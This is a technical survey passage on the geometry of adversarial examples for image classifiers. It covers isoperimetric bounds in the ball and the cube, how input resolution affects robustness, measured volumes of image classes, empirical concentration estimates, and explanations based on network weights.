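For one photograph of a cat, the attack needed a perturbation of length 1.94 to change the label. Of the 2,000 random perturbations, each of length about 19.4, 83 also changed it. At that error rate, isoperimetry puts the median noisy copy within about 0.61 of an error. If the boundary is nearly flat, the clean photograph is also about 0.61 from an error, less than a third of the distance the attack found. The attack probably overestimated the distance because it searched in only one direction, though the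 boundary's curvature could also explain part of the discrepancy.

Random noise is a poor test only when the boundary is far away compared with δ/√n, the typical distance that noise of size δ moves a point in any given direction. Sutton and colleagues illustrate this with a ball cut into two touching halves, one for each class. A random point in the unit ball is typically about 1/√n from the cut, so the probability that noise of a fixed length changes its label does not vanish as n grows. For noise drawn from a ball of radius 1, this probability approaches 1/4. If a gap of fixed width separates the halves, the probability falls exponentially with n.

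### Training with noise

Ford and colleagues found that training on noisy images moderately improved adversarial robustness, whereas Sutton and colleagues found that it did little to reduce the share of vulnerable images and greatly reduced accuracy when the noise was strong. But Sutton and colleagues counted an image as vulnerable if any perturbation they tried, up to length 5, succeeded, so the share could stay the same even if the distance to the nearest error increased. When they trained with noise of up to 0.5 per value, the average length of a successful perturbation grew from 0.37 to 0.71 for telling birds from cats, but shrank from 1.25 to 1.01 for telling aeroplanes from cars.

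In a larger comparison, *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) evaluated 229 models trained by 13 methods on seven datasets. In most cases, adversarial training improved robustness to both random and adversarial perturbations, and it usually did better on both than methods designed for random noise. Those methods were more accurate on clean images.

The formula for a flat boundary may explain why the benefit is so uneven. Reducing the error rate in noise from 1% to 0.1% moves the boundary only from 2.33σ to 3.09σ away. Doubling the distance to 4.65σ would require reducing the error rate to about two in a million, and training on random samples provides few examples of the rare errors that remain.

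## What the dimension does to the bounds

Extra dimensions help an adversary equally in the unit ball and the unit cube, if the perturbation is measured relative to the set's diameter. The bound for the ball, ½·e^(−(n+2)ε²/2), has n in its exponent. The ℓ2 bound for the cube, ½·e^(−πε²), does not, because the cube's diameter grows with n and the ball's stays fixed.

### How far apart random points are

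Two random points in the unit ball are about √2 apart in any high dimension. In the cube, the squared difference between two random brightness values averages 1/6, so two random points are typically about √(n/6) apart.

In the cube, each coordinate of a random point has standard deviation 1/√12 ≈ 0.289 for every n. In the unit ball, the squares of all n coordinates add up to at most 1, so each coordinate has a standard deviation of about 1/√n. From 99% of the space, an adversary can reach a set that fills half the volume by moving at most 2.33 of these standard deviations in the ball and 3.21 in the cube. Two random points are √(2n) standard deviations apart, because they differ in all n coordinates. So in both spaces, the adversary's step shrinks like 1/√n relative to the distance between random points.

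The table gives the distance ε that covers 99% of each space, calculated from the exact forms of the bounds. The ratios compare ε with the typical distance between two random points. The last column is the change to each brightness value in the cube if the adversary spreads the perturbation equally across all the values.

| n | Ball: ε | Ball: ratio | Cube: ε | Cube: typical distance | Cube: ratio | Cube: change per value |
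|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | 0.083 | 5.9% | 0.93 | 11.4 | 8.1% | 0.033 (8.5 brightness steps) |
| 3,072 | 0.042 | 3.0% | 0.93 | 22.6 | 4.1% | 0.017 (4.3 steps) |
| 150,528 | 0.0060 | 0.42% | 0.93 | 158 | 0.59% | 0.0024 (0.6 steps) |

### Bodies of volume 1

Another way to compare the two spaces is to give them the same volume. The unit ball's volume is tiny in high dimension, about 10^(−653) when n = 784. To have volume 1, the ball needs a radius of 6.8 in that dimension, and Ismailov and colleagues give the radius for large n as about √(n/(2πe)). Dividing ε by this radius turns the exponent nε²/2 into

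(n/2)·ε²·(2πe/n) = πe·ε² ≈ 8.54ε².

The dimension cancels, as it does for the cube. If a set fills half of this ball, at most about 1 − Φ(4.13ε) of the ball lies outside the set's ε-neighbourhood, so at least about 99% lies within 0.56 of the set. The cube theorem requires a distance of 0.93 for the same coverage, and the cosine set shows that no theorem that holds for cubes of every dimension could require less than 0.74. Neighbourhoods initially grow faster in the ball because the smallest cut that halves it has area close to √e ≈ 1.65, while the half-cube's boundary has area 1.

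According to Ismailov and colleagues, the greatest distance between two sets of volume v in the ball of volume 1 approaches 2|Φ⁻¹(v)|/√(2πe) as n grows. The limit is 1.13 for two sets of volume 1%, and 2.30 for two sets of volume one in a million. But the average distance between two random points grows at least like √(n/(2πe)) in every convex body of volume 1. This is because a ball around any point with radius slightly less than √(n/(2πe)) has almost no volume, so nearly all of the body lies farther away.

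They use the same fact to show that the ball is the best case among centrally symmetric bodies. Nearly every point of such a body is at least about as far from the centre as the surface of the ball of volume 1. The body therefore spreads at least as widely as the ball, on average over all directions. So in some direction, two slices of volume v at opposite ends are at least as far apart as in the ball, to within an error that vanishes as n grows.

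The greatest distance also stays bounded in a simplex, the high-dimensional version of a triangle, but it is larger. A simplex of volume 1 has edges of length about √2·n/e. Ismailov and colleagues cut it in half between two corners and shrink each half towards its own corner until its volume is v. In high dimension this takes only a slight shrinkage, by a fraction of about ln(1/(2v))/n. Multiplied by the edge length, it opens a gap of

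(√2/e)·ln(1/(2v)),

and n cancels again. For v equal to one in a million, the gap is 6.8, while in the cube two sets of that volume are never more than 3.8 apart.

Volume 1 alone does not bound the distance between two parts of a region. A box of volume 1 can have any length L in one direction, and the 1% slices at its two ends are then 0.98L apart.

### Mean squared perturbation

The change per value in the table is the square root of the mean squared perturbation γ = ε²/n. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues restate the cube bound in terms of γ. The exponent πε² becomes πnγ, so the volume outside the neighbourhood of a set that fills half the cube is at most

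½·e^(−πnγ).

For a fixed γ, the bound on the volume outside the neighbourhood falls exponentially with n. If the perturbation changes each value by one brightness step out of 255, the exact normal tail gives a volume of at most 39% when n = 784, 29% when n = 3,072 and 0.007% when n = 150,528.

In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) recommend a budget proportional to n^(1/p) for every ℓp distance, which for ℓ2 means a fixed γ. This scaling keeps the typical change per value the same at every resolution. It also keeps the ratio of the perturbation's length to the image's length constant, so a fixed γ may correspond roughly to a fixed threshold of human perception. Shafahi and colleagues also consider it reasonable for ε to grow like √n, since the cube's diameter does. Their paper shows perturbations of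 length 10 to an ImageNet photograph, which is under 7 brightness steps per value when spread over the 150,528 values.

### Perturbations of order √n and of order 1/√n

Some papers give the perturbation an adversary needs as order √n, and others as order 1/√n. Mahloujifar and colleagues use both in one paper and explain in a remark that they usually describe the same result. When distance is normalised to give a diameter of 1, the required perturbation is of order 1/√n. When distance counts changed coordinates, as in Talagrand's ℓ0 bound, the diameter is n and the required perturbation is of order √n. The ℓ2 distance on the unit cube lies between these cases.

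Dividing ℓ2 distance in the cube by the diameter √n gives √γ, so the normalised cube bound is the same as the bound in terms of mean squared perturbation.

The choice of scale also determines which space appears to have the stronger bound. The table shows the exponent k, with the bound written as ½·e^(−k).

| Quantity set to 1 | Ball | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| Radius of the ball, side of the cube | (n+2)ε²/2 | 3.14ε² |
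| Volume | about 8.54ε² | 3.14ε² |
| Diameter | 2(n+2)ε² | 3.14nε² |
| Typical distance between random points | about nε² | 0.52nε² |

The cube has the larger exponent when the two shapes have equal diameters, but the ball has the larger one when they have equal volumes or equal typical distances between points. The cube's diameter overstates how spread out it is, because it measures the distance between opposite corners. Two random points in the cube are typically only 0.41 times the diameter apart, compared with 0.71 times in the ball.

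Dube (2018), in *High Dimensional Spaces, Deep Learning and Adversarial Examples*, concludes that the average unnormalised ℓ2 distance from an image to the edge of its decision region is of order 1/√n, which has a different meaning from the other 1/√n results. In a ball-shaped region of radius R, a random point is on average R/(n+1) from the surface. If brightness values run from 0 to 1, R is at most about √n/2, so the average distance is at most about 0.018 when n = 784. Among regions of a given volume, the ball has the largest average distance to its surface.

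By contrast, a random point of the half-cube x₁ > 1/2 is on average 0.25 from the other half, whatever the dimension. The two results are compatible because Dube assumes that other labels surround each region. Most of the half-cube's surface lies on the faces of the cube, and crossing these would make a pixel darker than black or brighter than white. Dube's estimate therefore does not cover regions that extend to the faces of the cube.

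### Enlarging an image

Classifiers of high-resolution photographs are easier to fool than classifiers of small digits, and many researchers concluded that dimension is the cause. Shafahi and colleagues argue that the density bound U_c changes as the dimension n grows, and they use enlarged digits to show why. If U_c stayed the same, the first theorem about adversarial examples would support the researchers' conclusion, because at fixed γ nearly every image in a class would be mislabelled or vulnerable once n was large enough.

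They replace each pixel of an MNIST digit with a b × b block of identical pixels. This raises the number of dimensions from 784 to 784b² and multiplies the ℓ2 distance between any two digits by b. They prove that the unavoidable perturbations grow by the same factor. Suppose that, for every classifier of the original digits, a random image from class c has an adversarial example within ε with probability at least p. Then, for every classifier of the enlarged digits, a random image from that class has one within bε with probability at least p, and the converse also holds.

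**From small to large.** Any classifier F of enlarged digits gives a classifier of small digits, which enlarges its input and applies F. By assumption, a perturbation of length at most ε fools the small-digit classifier with probability at least p. Enlarging the perturbed digit then gives an input that fools F and lies within bε of the enlarged original.

**From large to small.** Any classifier f of small digits gives a classifier of large images that averages each block of b² pixels and then applies f. By assumption, a perturbation of length at most bε fools the large-image classifier with probability at least p. The square of an average is at most the average of the squares, so averaging the blocks divides the perturbation's squared length by at least b². The averaged perturbation therefore has length at most ε, and it fools f.

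In terms of γ, nothing changes, since (bε)²/(b²n) = ε²/n. Shafahi and colleagues note that similar results hold for other image datasets and other ℓp distances. For ℓ∞ the unavoidable perturbation stays the same, and for ℓ0 it grows by a factor of b². (Averaging does not prove the ℓ0 version, because changing one pixel changes the average of its whole block. A classifier that assigns each large image to the nearest safe digit does prove it.)

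The first theorem still holds for the enlarged digits, so U_c must rise. If a classifier keeps half of a class safe at ε = 2, the theorem implies that U_c is at least e^(4π), or about 290,000. Putting block averaging in front of this classifier keeps half the class safe at ε = 8 for 112 × 112 images. If the region for that class still fills at most half the cube, U_c must be at least e^(64π), or about 10^87.

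The theorem requires U_c to grow at least as fast as the exponential shrinks, though Shafahi and colleagues write that it grows at exactly that rate. The enlarged digits lie in a 784-dimensional slice of the larger cube, which has volume zero, so their U_c is infinite and the theorem guarantees nothing about them.

### Higher resolution with real detail

The averaging half of the proof applies to sharper photographs, which contain new detail, as well as to images enlarged by repeating pixels, which do not. It requires only that averaging the blocks of a large image gives the corresponding small image. A high-resolution classifier can then average first and apply the best low-resolution classifier. It labels a large image correctly whenever the low-resolution classifier labels the small one correctly, and averaging does not increase the mean squared size of a perturbation.

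The best achievable robustness at a given γ therefore never falls as resolution rises. It may improve, because the extra detail can help tell classes apart. If some classifier keeps a fixed share of a class safe at low resolution, U_c must grow exponentially with n, provided again that the class's region fills at most half the cube.

This supports the view of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues that higher resolution "should help, not hurt". They blame the networks instead of the images. In a simplified example, an output is a weighted sum of n inputs. Standard initialisation gives each weight a variance of 1/n, so a typical weight is about 1/√n in size. An adversary who changes every input by ε, in the direction of its weight's sign, moves the output by about n·ε/√n = ε√n. Going from 28 × 28 to 112 × 112 pixels therefore quadruples the effect of the same change per pixel.

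To prevent this growth, the average weight would have to shrink like 1/n. Block averaging achieves that rate because it divides the weight of each pixel in the small image equally among b² pixels in the large one. Random initial weights do not have this structure. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that the sensitivity of most common feedforward networks grows like √n at initialisation. In their experiments, the dependence on n persisted after ordinary and adversarial training, but it weakened and eventually vanished as they increased the training penalty on large gradients.

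Shafahi and colleagues suggest the related defence of compressing images to fewer dimensions before classifying them. This could make an existing network more robust if it does not reduce accuracy too much or raise U_c substantially.

### Experiments with enlarged digits

In 2018 Shafahi and colleagues trained networks on digits of 28 × 28, 56 × 56 and 112 × 112 pixels, changing only the fully connected layer to fit the larger inputs. After ordinary training, the networks for enlarged digits were far easier to fool than the network for the originals. By the enlargement theorem, the best achievable classifiers do not have this weakness, so the training must have caused it.

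With adversarial training, by contrast, the curve of the share of images fooled against ε was twice as wide for 56 × 56 digits as for 28 × 28 digits, and twice as wide again for 112 × 112 digits. Each curve also rose abruptly at a critical ε. The first theorem's guarantee has this shape when U_c is large. For U_c = 10^100, the guaranteed share of mislabelled or vulnerable images is zero up to ε = 8.55 and reaches 99% at ε = 8.63.

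Shafahi and colleagues took the doubling and the abrupt rise as signs that these networks were close to the fundamental limit. The doubling is weak evidence for that. Any classifier for small digits, however fragile, can handle digits twice as wide if blocks of pixels are averaged first, and its curve then becomes exactly twice as wide. The doubling shows that adversarial training found solutions of similar quality at all three sizes, but they could still be far from the best possible. The abrupt rise could also come from training against perturbations of limited size.

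Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider the enlarged digits too simple to settle how dimension affects robustness, and in their 2026 experiments with natural images, higher resolutions were easier to attack. If they made their smaller images by block averaging, then adding an averaging step in front of a network for those images would have kept its robustness per value at the higher resolutions.

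Shafahi and colleagues also compared two ten-class datasets of nearly equal dimension. The 56 × 56 digits have 3,136 values per image, and the CIFAR-10 photographs have 3,072. The CIFAR-10 network was far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training, and dimension cannot explain that gap.

They explain this by saying that CIFAR-10 classes are more varied. Neighbouring pixels are less strongly correlated in photographs than in digits, so the classes should be less concentrated and have a smaller U_c. But they did not estimate U_c for either dataset, and the datasets differ in other ways that affect robustness. Digits are mostly black and white, with large differences between classes, while two photographs from different classes can share most of their colours and background.

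## Whether real image classes meet the assumptions

The first theorem about adversarial examples is informative only if the density bound U_c is not too large, but measurements suggest that U_c is enormous for photographs.

### What robustness requires of a class

A class is localised if nearly all its probability lies in a set of volume at most about e^(−λn), for some fixed λ > 0. Pal, Sulam and Vidal proved in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) that a robust classifier can exist only if some class is localised. They call such classes "concentrated", but Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues use "localised" to avoid confusion with concentration of measure.

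The theorem concerns images in the unit ball. Suppose a classifier mislabels at most a fraction δ of images, including those it mislabels only after a perturbation of length ε. Then at least one class has a fraction 1 − δ of its probability in a set of volume at most C·e^(−εn), where C is the volume of the region the classifier assigns to that class.

The proof uses the Brunn–Minkowski inequality. Let A be the region, and let A′ contain the points of A whose surrounding ball of radius ε lies entirely in A. Adding a ball of radius ε to A′ gives a set that still lies in A. If B is the unit ball, then

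vol(A)^(1/n) ≥ vol(A′)^(1/n) + ε·vol(B)^(1/n).

Since A lies inside B, we can replace vol(B) by vol(A). Rearranging gives vol(A′) ≤ (1 − ε)^n·vol(A), which is at most e^(−εn)·vol(A).

In this argument, points near the surface of the ball count as unsafe, even though an adversary cannot leave the ball. Pal and colleagues therefore assume that every image is at least some fixed distance, such as 0.1, from the surface, and that ε is no larger than that distance. But this assumption already implies most of the conclusion, because a ball of radius 0.9 has only 0.9^n of the unit ball's volume. Every class inside it is therefore localised, whether or not a robust classifier exists.

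Without the assumption, the stated rate is wrong. For n = 784 and ε = 0.1, the safe points of a half-ball fill 0.25% of the unit ball, but the formula gives an upper bound below 10^(−36) on that fraction.

The cube theorem gives a version that needs no such assumption. If a region fills at most half the cube, its safe points have volume at most ½·e^(−πε²), or ½·e^(−πnγ) in terms of the mean squared perturbation γ. A classifier can therefore keep most of a class safe at a fixed γ only if the class is localised with λ at least about πγ. For γ = 10⁻⁴, λ need only be about 0.0003.

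One class need not meet the requirement, because its region may fill more than half the cube. Pal and colleagues give the example of a dataset with 95% dogs and 5% cats. A classifier that always outputs "dog" classifies 95% of the images correctly, and no perturbation changes its output.

### When separation is enough

Localisation alone does not guarantee that a robust classifier exists, since all the classes could occupy the same small set. Pal and colleagues add a condition on separation. Suppose each class k has a set S_k that contains at least 1 − δ of the class's probability, and at most a share η of each class lies within 2ε of the other classes' sets. Then some classifier mislabels at most a share δ + η of images under perturbations of length ε.

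The classifier gives label k to every point that is within ε of S_k and farther than ε from all the other sets. If an image in S_k is more than 2ε from the other sets, a step of length ε leaves it within ε of S_k and more than ε from the others, so its label does not change.

This proof does not use volume, but the separation still limits it. If two sets in the cube are more than 2ε apart, their ε-neighbourhoods do not overlap, so at least one neighbourhood fills at most half the cube. By the cube theorem, the set inside that neighbourhood has volume at most ½·e^(−πε²), the same limit as in the necessary condition.

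Pal and colleagues illustrate the theorem with two equally likely classes on a sphere. The first lies within an angle of 0.1 of a point P, with its images spread evenly over the possible angles, which makes its density infinite at P. The second is uniform over the rest of the sphere. If the classifier separates them at angle 0.1, a perturbation of 0.02 can fool it on only 20% of the first class. In high dimension, nearly all of the second class stays safe until the perturbation is close to a quarter-turn. The second class is not localised, but its region fills more than half the sphere.

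Some separation between classes is also necessary. If two images from different classes are at most 2ε apart, their midpoint is within ε of both. The classifier gives the midpoint only one label, so at least one of the two images is mislabelled or vulnerable. Separation is much harder to check for a whole distribution of photographs than for a sample. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider checking the whole distribution generally intractable, so they measured localisation instead.

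### Measuring the volume of image classes

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated volumes for three datasets. VegSeed contains photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed, and Food-30 contains photographs of 30 dishes. ResynthDB contains images from ten image generators, and the task is to identify which generator made each image.

For each class, they computed the principal components of the images, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. They then found the smallest box aligned with these directions that contained every image in the sample. They estimated λ as −ln(volume of the box)/n, so e^(−λ) is the geometric mean of the box's side lengths.

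A box has positive volume only if the sample contains more images than dimensions. A 96 × 96 colour image has 27,648 dimensions, but VegSeed has only 300 photographs per class. The researchers therefore made at least 30,000 images per class by flipping, rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing the originals.

The table gives the average λ over the classes of each dataset. The last two columns give λ for a box around images from all classes together, estimated from random samples of 35,000 images.

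| Dataset | 32 × 32 | 48 × 48 | 64 × 64 | 96 × 96 | All classes, 32 × 32 | All classes, 96 × 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.80 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 2.91 | 0.43 | 2.31 |
| Food-30 | 0.82 | 1.17 | 1.53 | 2.27 | 0.65 | 1.86 |
| ResynthDB | 1.28 | 1.66 | 2.02 | 2.70 | 1.17 | 2.46 |

For VegSeed, the geometric mean of the side lengths falls from 0.45 at 32 × 32 to 0.054 (about 14 brightness steps) at 96 × 96. The volume therefore shrinks faster than exponentially as n grows. Most of the localisation is common to all the images in a dataset. At 96 × 96, λ is 2.46 for ResynthDB as a whole, and restricting the box to a single generator adds only 0.24 on average.

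### What these volumes do to the cube theorem

A class that lies in a box of volume e^(−λn) has a density of at least e^(λn) somewhere. For an average VegSeed class at 32 × 32, λn is about 2,458, so U_c is at least 10^1067. The theorem's guarantee is then at most

1 − ½·e^(λn − πε²).

This is positive only if ε exceeds √(λn/π), or about 28, ignoring the factor ½, which hardly matters here. That is more than the typical distance between two random points of the cube, which is 22.6. A perturbation of length 28, spread equally, changes each brightness value by about half its range.

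In terms of γ, the condition is γ > λ/π. The cube's diameter is √n, so no perturbation inside the cube has γ above 1. If λ is π or more, the theorem therefore guarantees nothing at any distance. VegSeed comes close to this at 96 × 96, where ε must exceed 160 and the diameter is 166.

A sharper isoperimetric inequality would not change the conclusion. Marton's method gives a coefficient of π²/2 on ε², the best possible at large distances. With that bound, the required distance for 32 × 32 images falls from 28 to 22.7, which is still about the distance between two random points.

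### How reliable the volumes are

The 300 original photographs of a VegSeed class span at most 299 directions around their average. Without the altered copies, the box would have zero width in at least 27,349 directions at 96 × 96 pixels. Its volume therefore depends heavily on how the researchers altered the photographs. They describe the alterations as a numerical device and do not claim that the enlarged sample represents the true class.

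The box also extends only as far as the most extreme images in the sample. New photographs of the same seeds could fall outside it, so a box containing the whole class might have to be larger.

λ is also overestimated when the number of images barely exceeds the number of dimensions. Principal components are fitted to the sample, so the narrowest directions look narrower than they are. For 30,000 independent draws from a normal distribution, the overestimate is about 0.03 for 32 × 32 images and 0.39 for 96 × 96 images, according to random matrix theory. The bias here may be larger, because altered copies of the same photograph are not independent. Since the bias grows with resolution, part of the rise in λ with resolution is an artefact.

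The box can also make λ too small, because a class may fill only a tiny part of it. If a class were normally distributed, nearly all its probability would lie in an ellipsoid much smaller than the box around 30,000 draws. Using the ellipsoid instead would raise λ by about 0.67.

These uncertainties make the exact values of λ doubtful, but they are very unlikely to change the conclusion about the theorem. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that attacks usually needed a γ between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁶. At γ = 10⁻⁴, the theorem guarantees something only if λ is below about 0.0003, less than a two-thousandth of the smallest average in the table.

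### Attacks at four resolutions

Trained networks may not be robust even where the theorem does not apply. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attacked 192 networks trained on the same three datasets at resolutions from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400. At each resolution, they trained four architectures in four ways: normally, with adversarial training, with JPEG compression of the input, and with a denoising step. For each correctly labelled image, the attack took small steps along the gradient until the predicted label changed.

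They summarised each network by the γ that was enough to fool it on 90% of these images. The table shows the most robust network at the lowest and highest resolutions, with γ converted to the ℓ2 length ε = √(γn).

| Dataset | γ, 64 × 64 | γ, 400 × 400 | Fall in γ | ε, 64 × 64 | ε, 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 6.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 15-fold | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food-30 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 6-fold | 2.0 | 5.2 |
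| ResynthDB | 7.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 22-fold | 0.9 | 1.3 |

Measured by γ, the networks became easier to fool as the resolution rose. On Food-30, the typical change per value fell from 4.5 brightness steps to 1.9. γ is the relevant measure for judging how visible a perturbation is, and these results support the researchers' conclusion that high-resolution classifiers are more vulnerable in practice.

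The perturbations became longer in ℓ2 length. The number of dimensions rises 39-fold between these resolutions, so ε grows unless γ falls by a larger factor. The images in the table are therefore farther from a decision boundary at the higher resolution, but that distance grew by a smaller factor than the cube's diameter did.

Some networks are exceptions to this pattern. On ResynthDB, γ fell by a factor of more than 39 for seven of the 16 combinations of architecture and training, so ε shrank. For the adversarially trained MobileNet, a small convolutional network, ε fell from 0.93 to 0.32.

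Neither measure shows that the geometry of the cube makes this vulnerability unavoidable. With the estimated λ of 1.53 for Food-30 at 64 × 64, the cube theorem gives no useful bound for ε below about 77, but the best network tested failed on 90% of images at ε = 2.0.

The block-averaging argument also suggests that high-resolution networks could be harder to fool. If we averaged the 4 × 4 blocks of a 256 × 256 food photograph and then applied the best 64 × 64 network, fooling this combined classifier would require an ε of about 7.9, compared with 4.1 for the best 256 × 256 network in the experiment. The estimate is approximate because the researchers made their small images by bilinear interpolation from the originals. The combined classifier would also have the lower accuracy that networks typically had at low resolution.

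One of the four architectures uses CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained on images paired with text. It resizes every image to 224 × 224 before processing it, which helps separate the effect of the image's dimension from that of the network's input dimension. On Food-30, the γ needed to fool the normally trained version still fell by a factor of 3.6 as image size rose from 64 × 64 to 256 × 256.

The adversary's freedom to change the image may explain part of this fall. When the network enlarges a 64 × 64 image, the adversary can only produce smooth changes in the enlarged version, which form a subspace with about a twelfth of the dimensions. By the √(n/m) rule of Fawzi and colleagues, confining the adversary to a random subspace of that size would raise the required γ about 12-fold. A smaller factor is plausible here because smooth changes are not random and networks may be especially sensitive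 to them.

### How fast error regions grow in real data

The argument about error regions works for any distribution of inputs with a small concentration function, even one whose images occupy no volume. To test whether geometry forces vulnerability for photographs, we need to know how fast a set's share of photographs grows as the set expands.

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues estimated this from samples in *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019). They looked for a set that contains at least a share α of the images and whose ε-neighbourhood contains as few images as possible. If a classifier's errors filled exactly that set, its error rate under attack would be the share of images in the neighbourhood. The smallest such share is therefore the lowest error rate under attack that any classifier with an error rate of at least α can achieve.

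The search has to exclude very complicated sets, because it could otherwise choose one that avoids the neighbourhoods of the sampled images but lies close to most new ones. Mahloujifar and colleagues used unions of balls for ℓ2 perturbations and the space outside a union of boxes for ℓ∞. They placed the boxes around dense clusters of images, so that the error set lay far from most of the data. They proved that the optimal value converges to the true one as the number of shapes T grows, if the sample contains at least T⁴ images. In practice they used at most 75 boxes and a search method that may miss the best set, and they checked the results on separate test images.

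The table compares the sets they found with robust networks from the literature at the time.

| Data and perturbation | Share of images in the set | Share in its neighbourhood | Network's error without attack | Network's error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞, 0.3 | 1.35% | 8.28% | 1.20% | 10.70% |
| MNIST, ℓ2, 1.5 | 1.08% | 2.12% | 1.00% | 20.00% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 14.22% | 29.21% | 12.70% | 52.96% |

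In the first row, the network was already close to the estimate. Concentration could account for at most about 10% of the network's errors under attack for MNIST with ℓ2 perturbations, and at most about 55% for CIFAR-10.

Real images differ most from uniform noise under the ℓ2 metric. In CIFAR-10, one set containing 5.12% of the images had a neighbourhood at ε = 0.98 that contained only 6.56% of them. For the uniform distribution on the cube, the isoperimetric theorem implies that the same neighbourhood of any set of that measure would fill at least about 80% of the cube.

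Prescott and colleagues improved the estimates by searching over half-spaces. They chose half-spaces because, for normally distributed data with unequal variances, the sets that grow most slowly in ℓ2 distance are half-spaces perpendicular to the direction of greatest variance. If the standard deviation in that direction is σ, expanding the half-space by ε moves its boundary only ε/σ standard deviations. The growth found on CIFAR-10 is what a normal distribution with σ ≈ 8 would produce.

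For CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ perturbations of 8/255, the estimate using boxes implied that a classifier with an error rate of about 5% could in principle still classify 82% of images correctly under attack. Using half-spaces instead raised this figure to more than 93%.

By contrast, the network in the table classified 47% of images correctly under attack. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues have since reported about 74% at this ε, then a record, in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). They also estimated that people would reach only about 90%, because some perturbations change what these small images appear to show. The concentration of the data does not explain the remaining gap.

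These estimates only bound the adversarial vulnerability that concentration makes unavoidable. The slow-growing set is chosen without regard to the labels, and it may be impossible to learn a classifier whose errors are exactly the points on one side of a hyperplane. Real errors probably cluster where classes are hard to tell apart. Xiao Zhang and David Evans later adapted the approach to account for uncertainty about labels.

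Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) did use the labels, deriving a lower bound on the error under attack from how closely the images of two classes can be matched. According to Prescott and colleagues, this bound is uninformative for ℓ∞ perturbations.

### Explanations that start from the network

If the geometry of the data does not force networks to be vulnerable, the cause may lie in the networks. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' result on random initial weights offers an explanation of this kind. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* offers another, with a main theorem that applies isoperimetry to random networks and needs only a single image.

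The simplest case is a fully connected network, in which every unit of the first layer receives the whole image. The network has random weights and a single output, whose sign is the label. Here n is even and the activation functions are odd, meaning that negating the input negates the output.

Rotating the image affects the distribution of outputs in the same way as rotating the first layer's random weights, and rotating the weights doesn't change their distribution. So we can fix the network and randomly rotate the image instead. The negative of each rotated image is also a rotated image, so, excluding outputs of zero, half of the rotated images receive a positive output and half a negative one. An isoperimetric inequality for the group of rotations then implies that nearly every rotation is close to one that gives the opposite label.

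With probability at least 1 − 2e^(−τ²/32), the label changes within a distance of τ/√(n−2) times the image's length. For a probability of 99%, this distance is 47% of the image's length when n = 784 and 3.4% when n = 150,528. The theorem holds for any distribution of images, including those with localised classes.

The convolutional version is weaker for photographs. A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position, so the proof can only rotate the channels, which are the values stored at each position. The number of channels then replaces n. A colour photograph has only three channels, so the guaranteed perturbation would be larger than the photograph itself. The theorem also covers fixed-depth networks with ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero, but the probability bound is weaker.

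Training changes the weights, so a theorem about random networks may not apply to trained ones. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) study networks that fit their training data, and assume that the data satisfy an isoperimetric inequality. Under this inequality, every 1-Lipschitz function deviates from its average by t or more with probability at most 2e^(−nt²/(2c)), for some constant c. This can hold for localised data, such as points spread uniformly over a low-dimensional sphere, if n is replaced by the sphere's dimension.

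Suppose a classifier with p parameters fits N training images, and some error on new images is unavoidable. Then the average distance from an image to the decision boundary is at most of order √(cp/(Nn)) or √(c/n), whichever is larger. Von Berg and colleagues conclude that a classifier needs about N·n parameters to fit the training images well and be highly stable. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, that is about 150 million parameters, up to an unspecified constant.

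However, if each label covers a substantial share of the data, the isoperimetric assumption alone keeps the average distance to the boundary at order √(c/n), whatever the number of parameters. The number of parameters matters more if each class forms a separate cluster with its own isoperimetric inequality, and von Berg and colleagues note that their proof extends to mixtures of such clusters. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, wider networks had a larger average distance to the boundary and higher test accuracy.

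Other results derive the vulnerability from training. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, consider data that lie in a linear subspace of the input space. The cube theorem gives no guarantee for such data, because they have volume zero. Training changes the first-layer weights only along the subspace, because every training example lies in it. The components of the weights perpendicular to the subspace keep their random initial values, and an adversary can use them to change the label with a small step perpendicular to the subspace.
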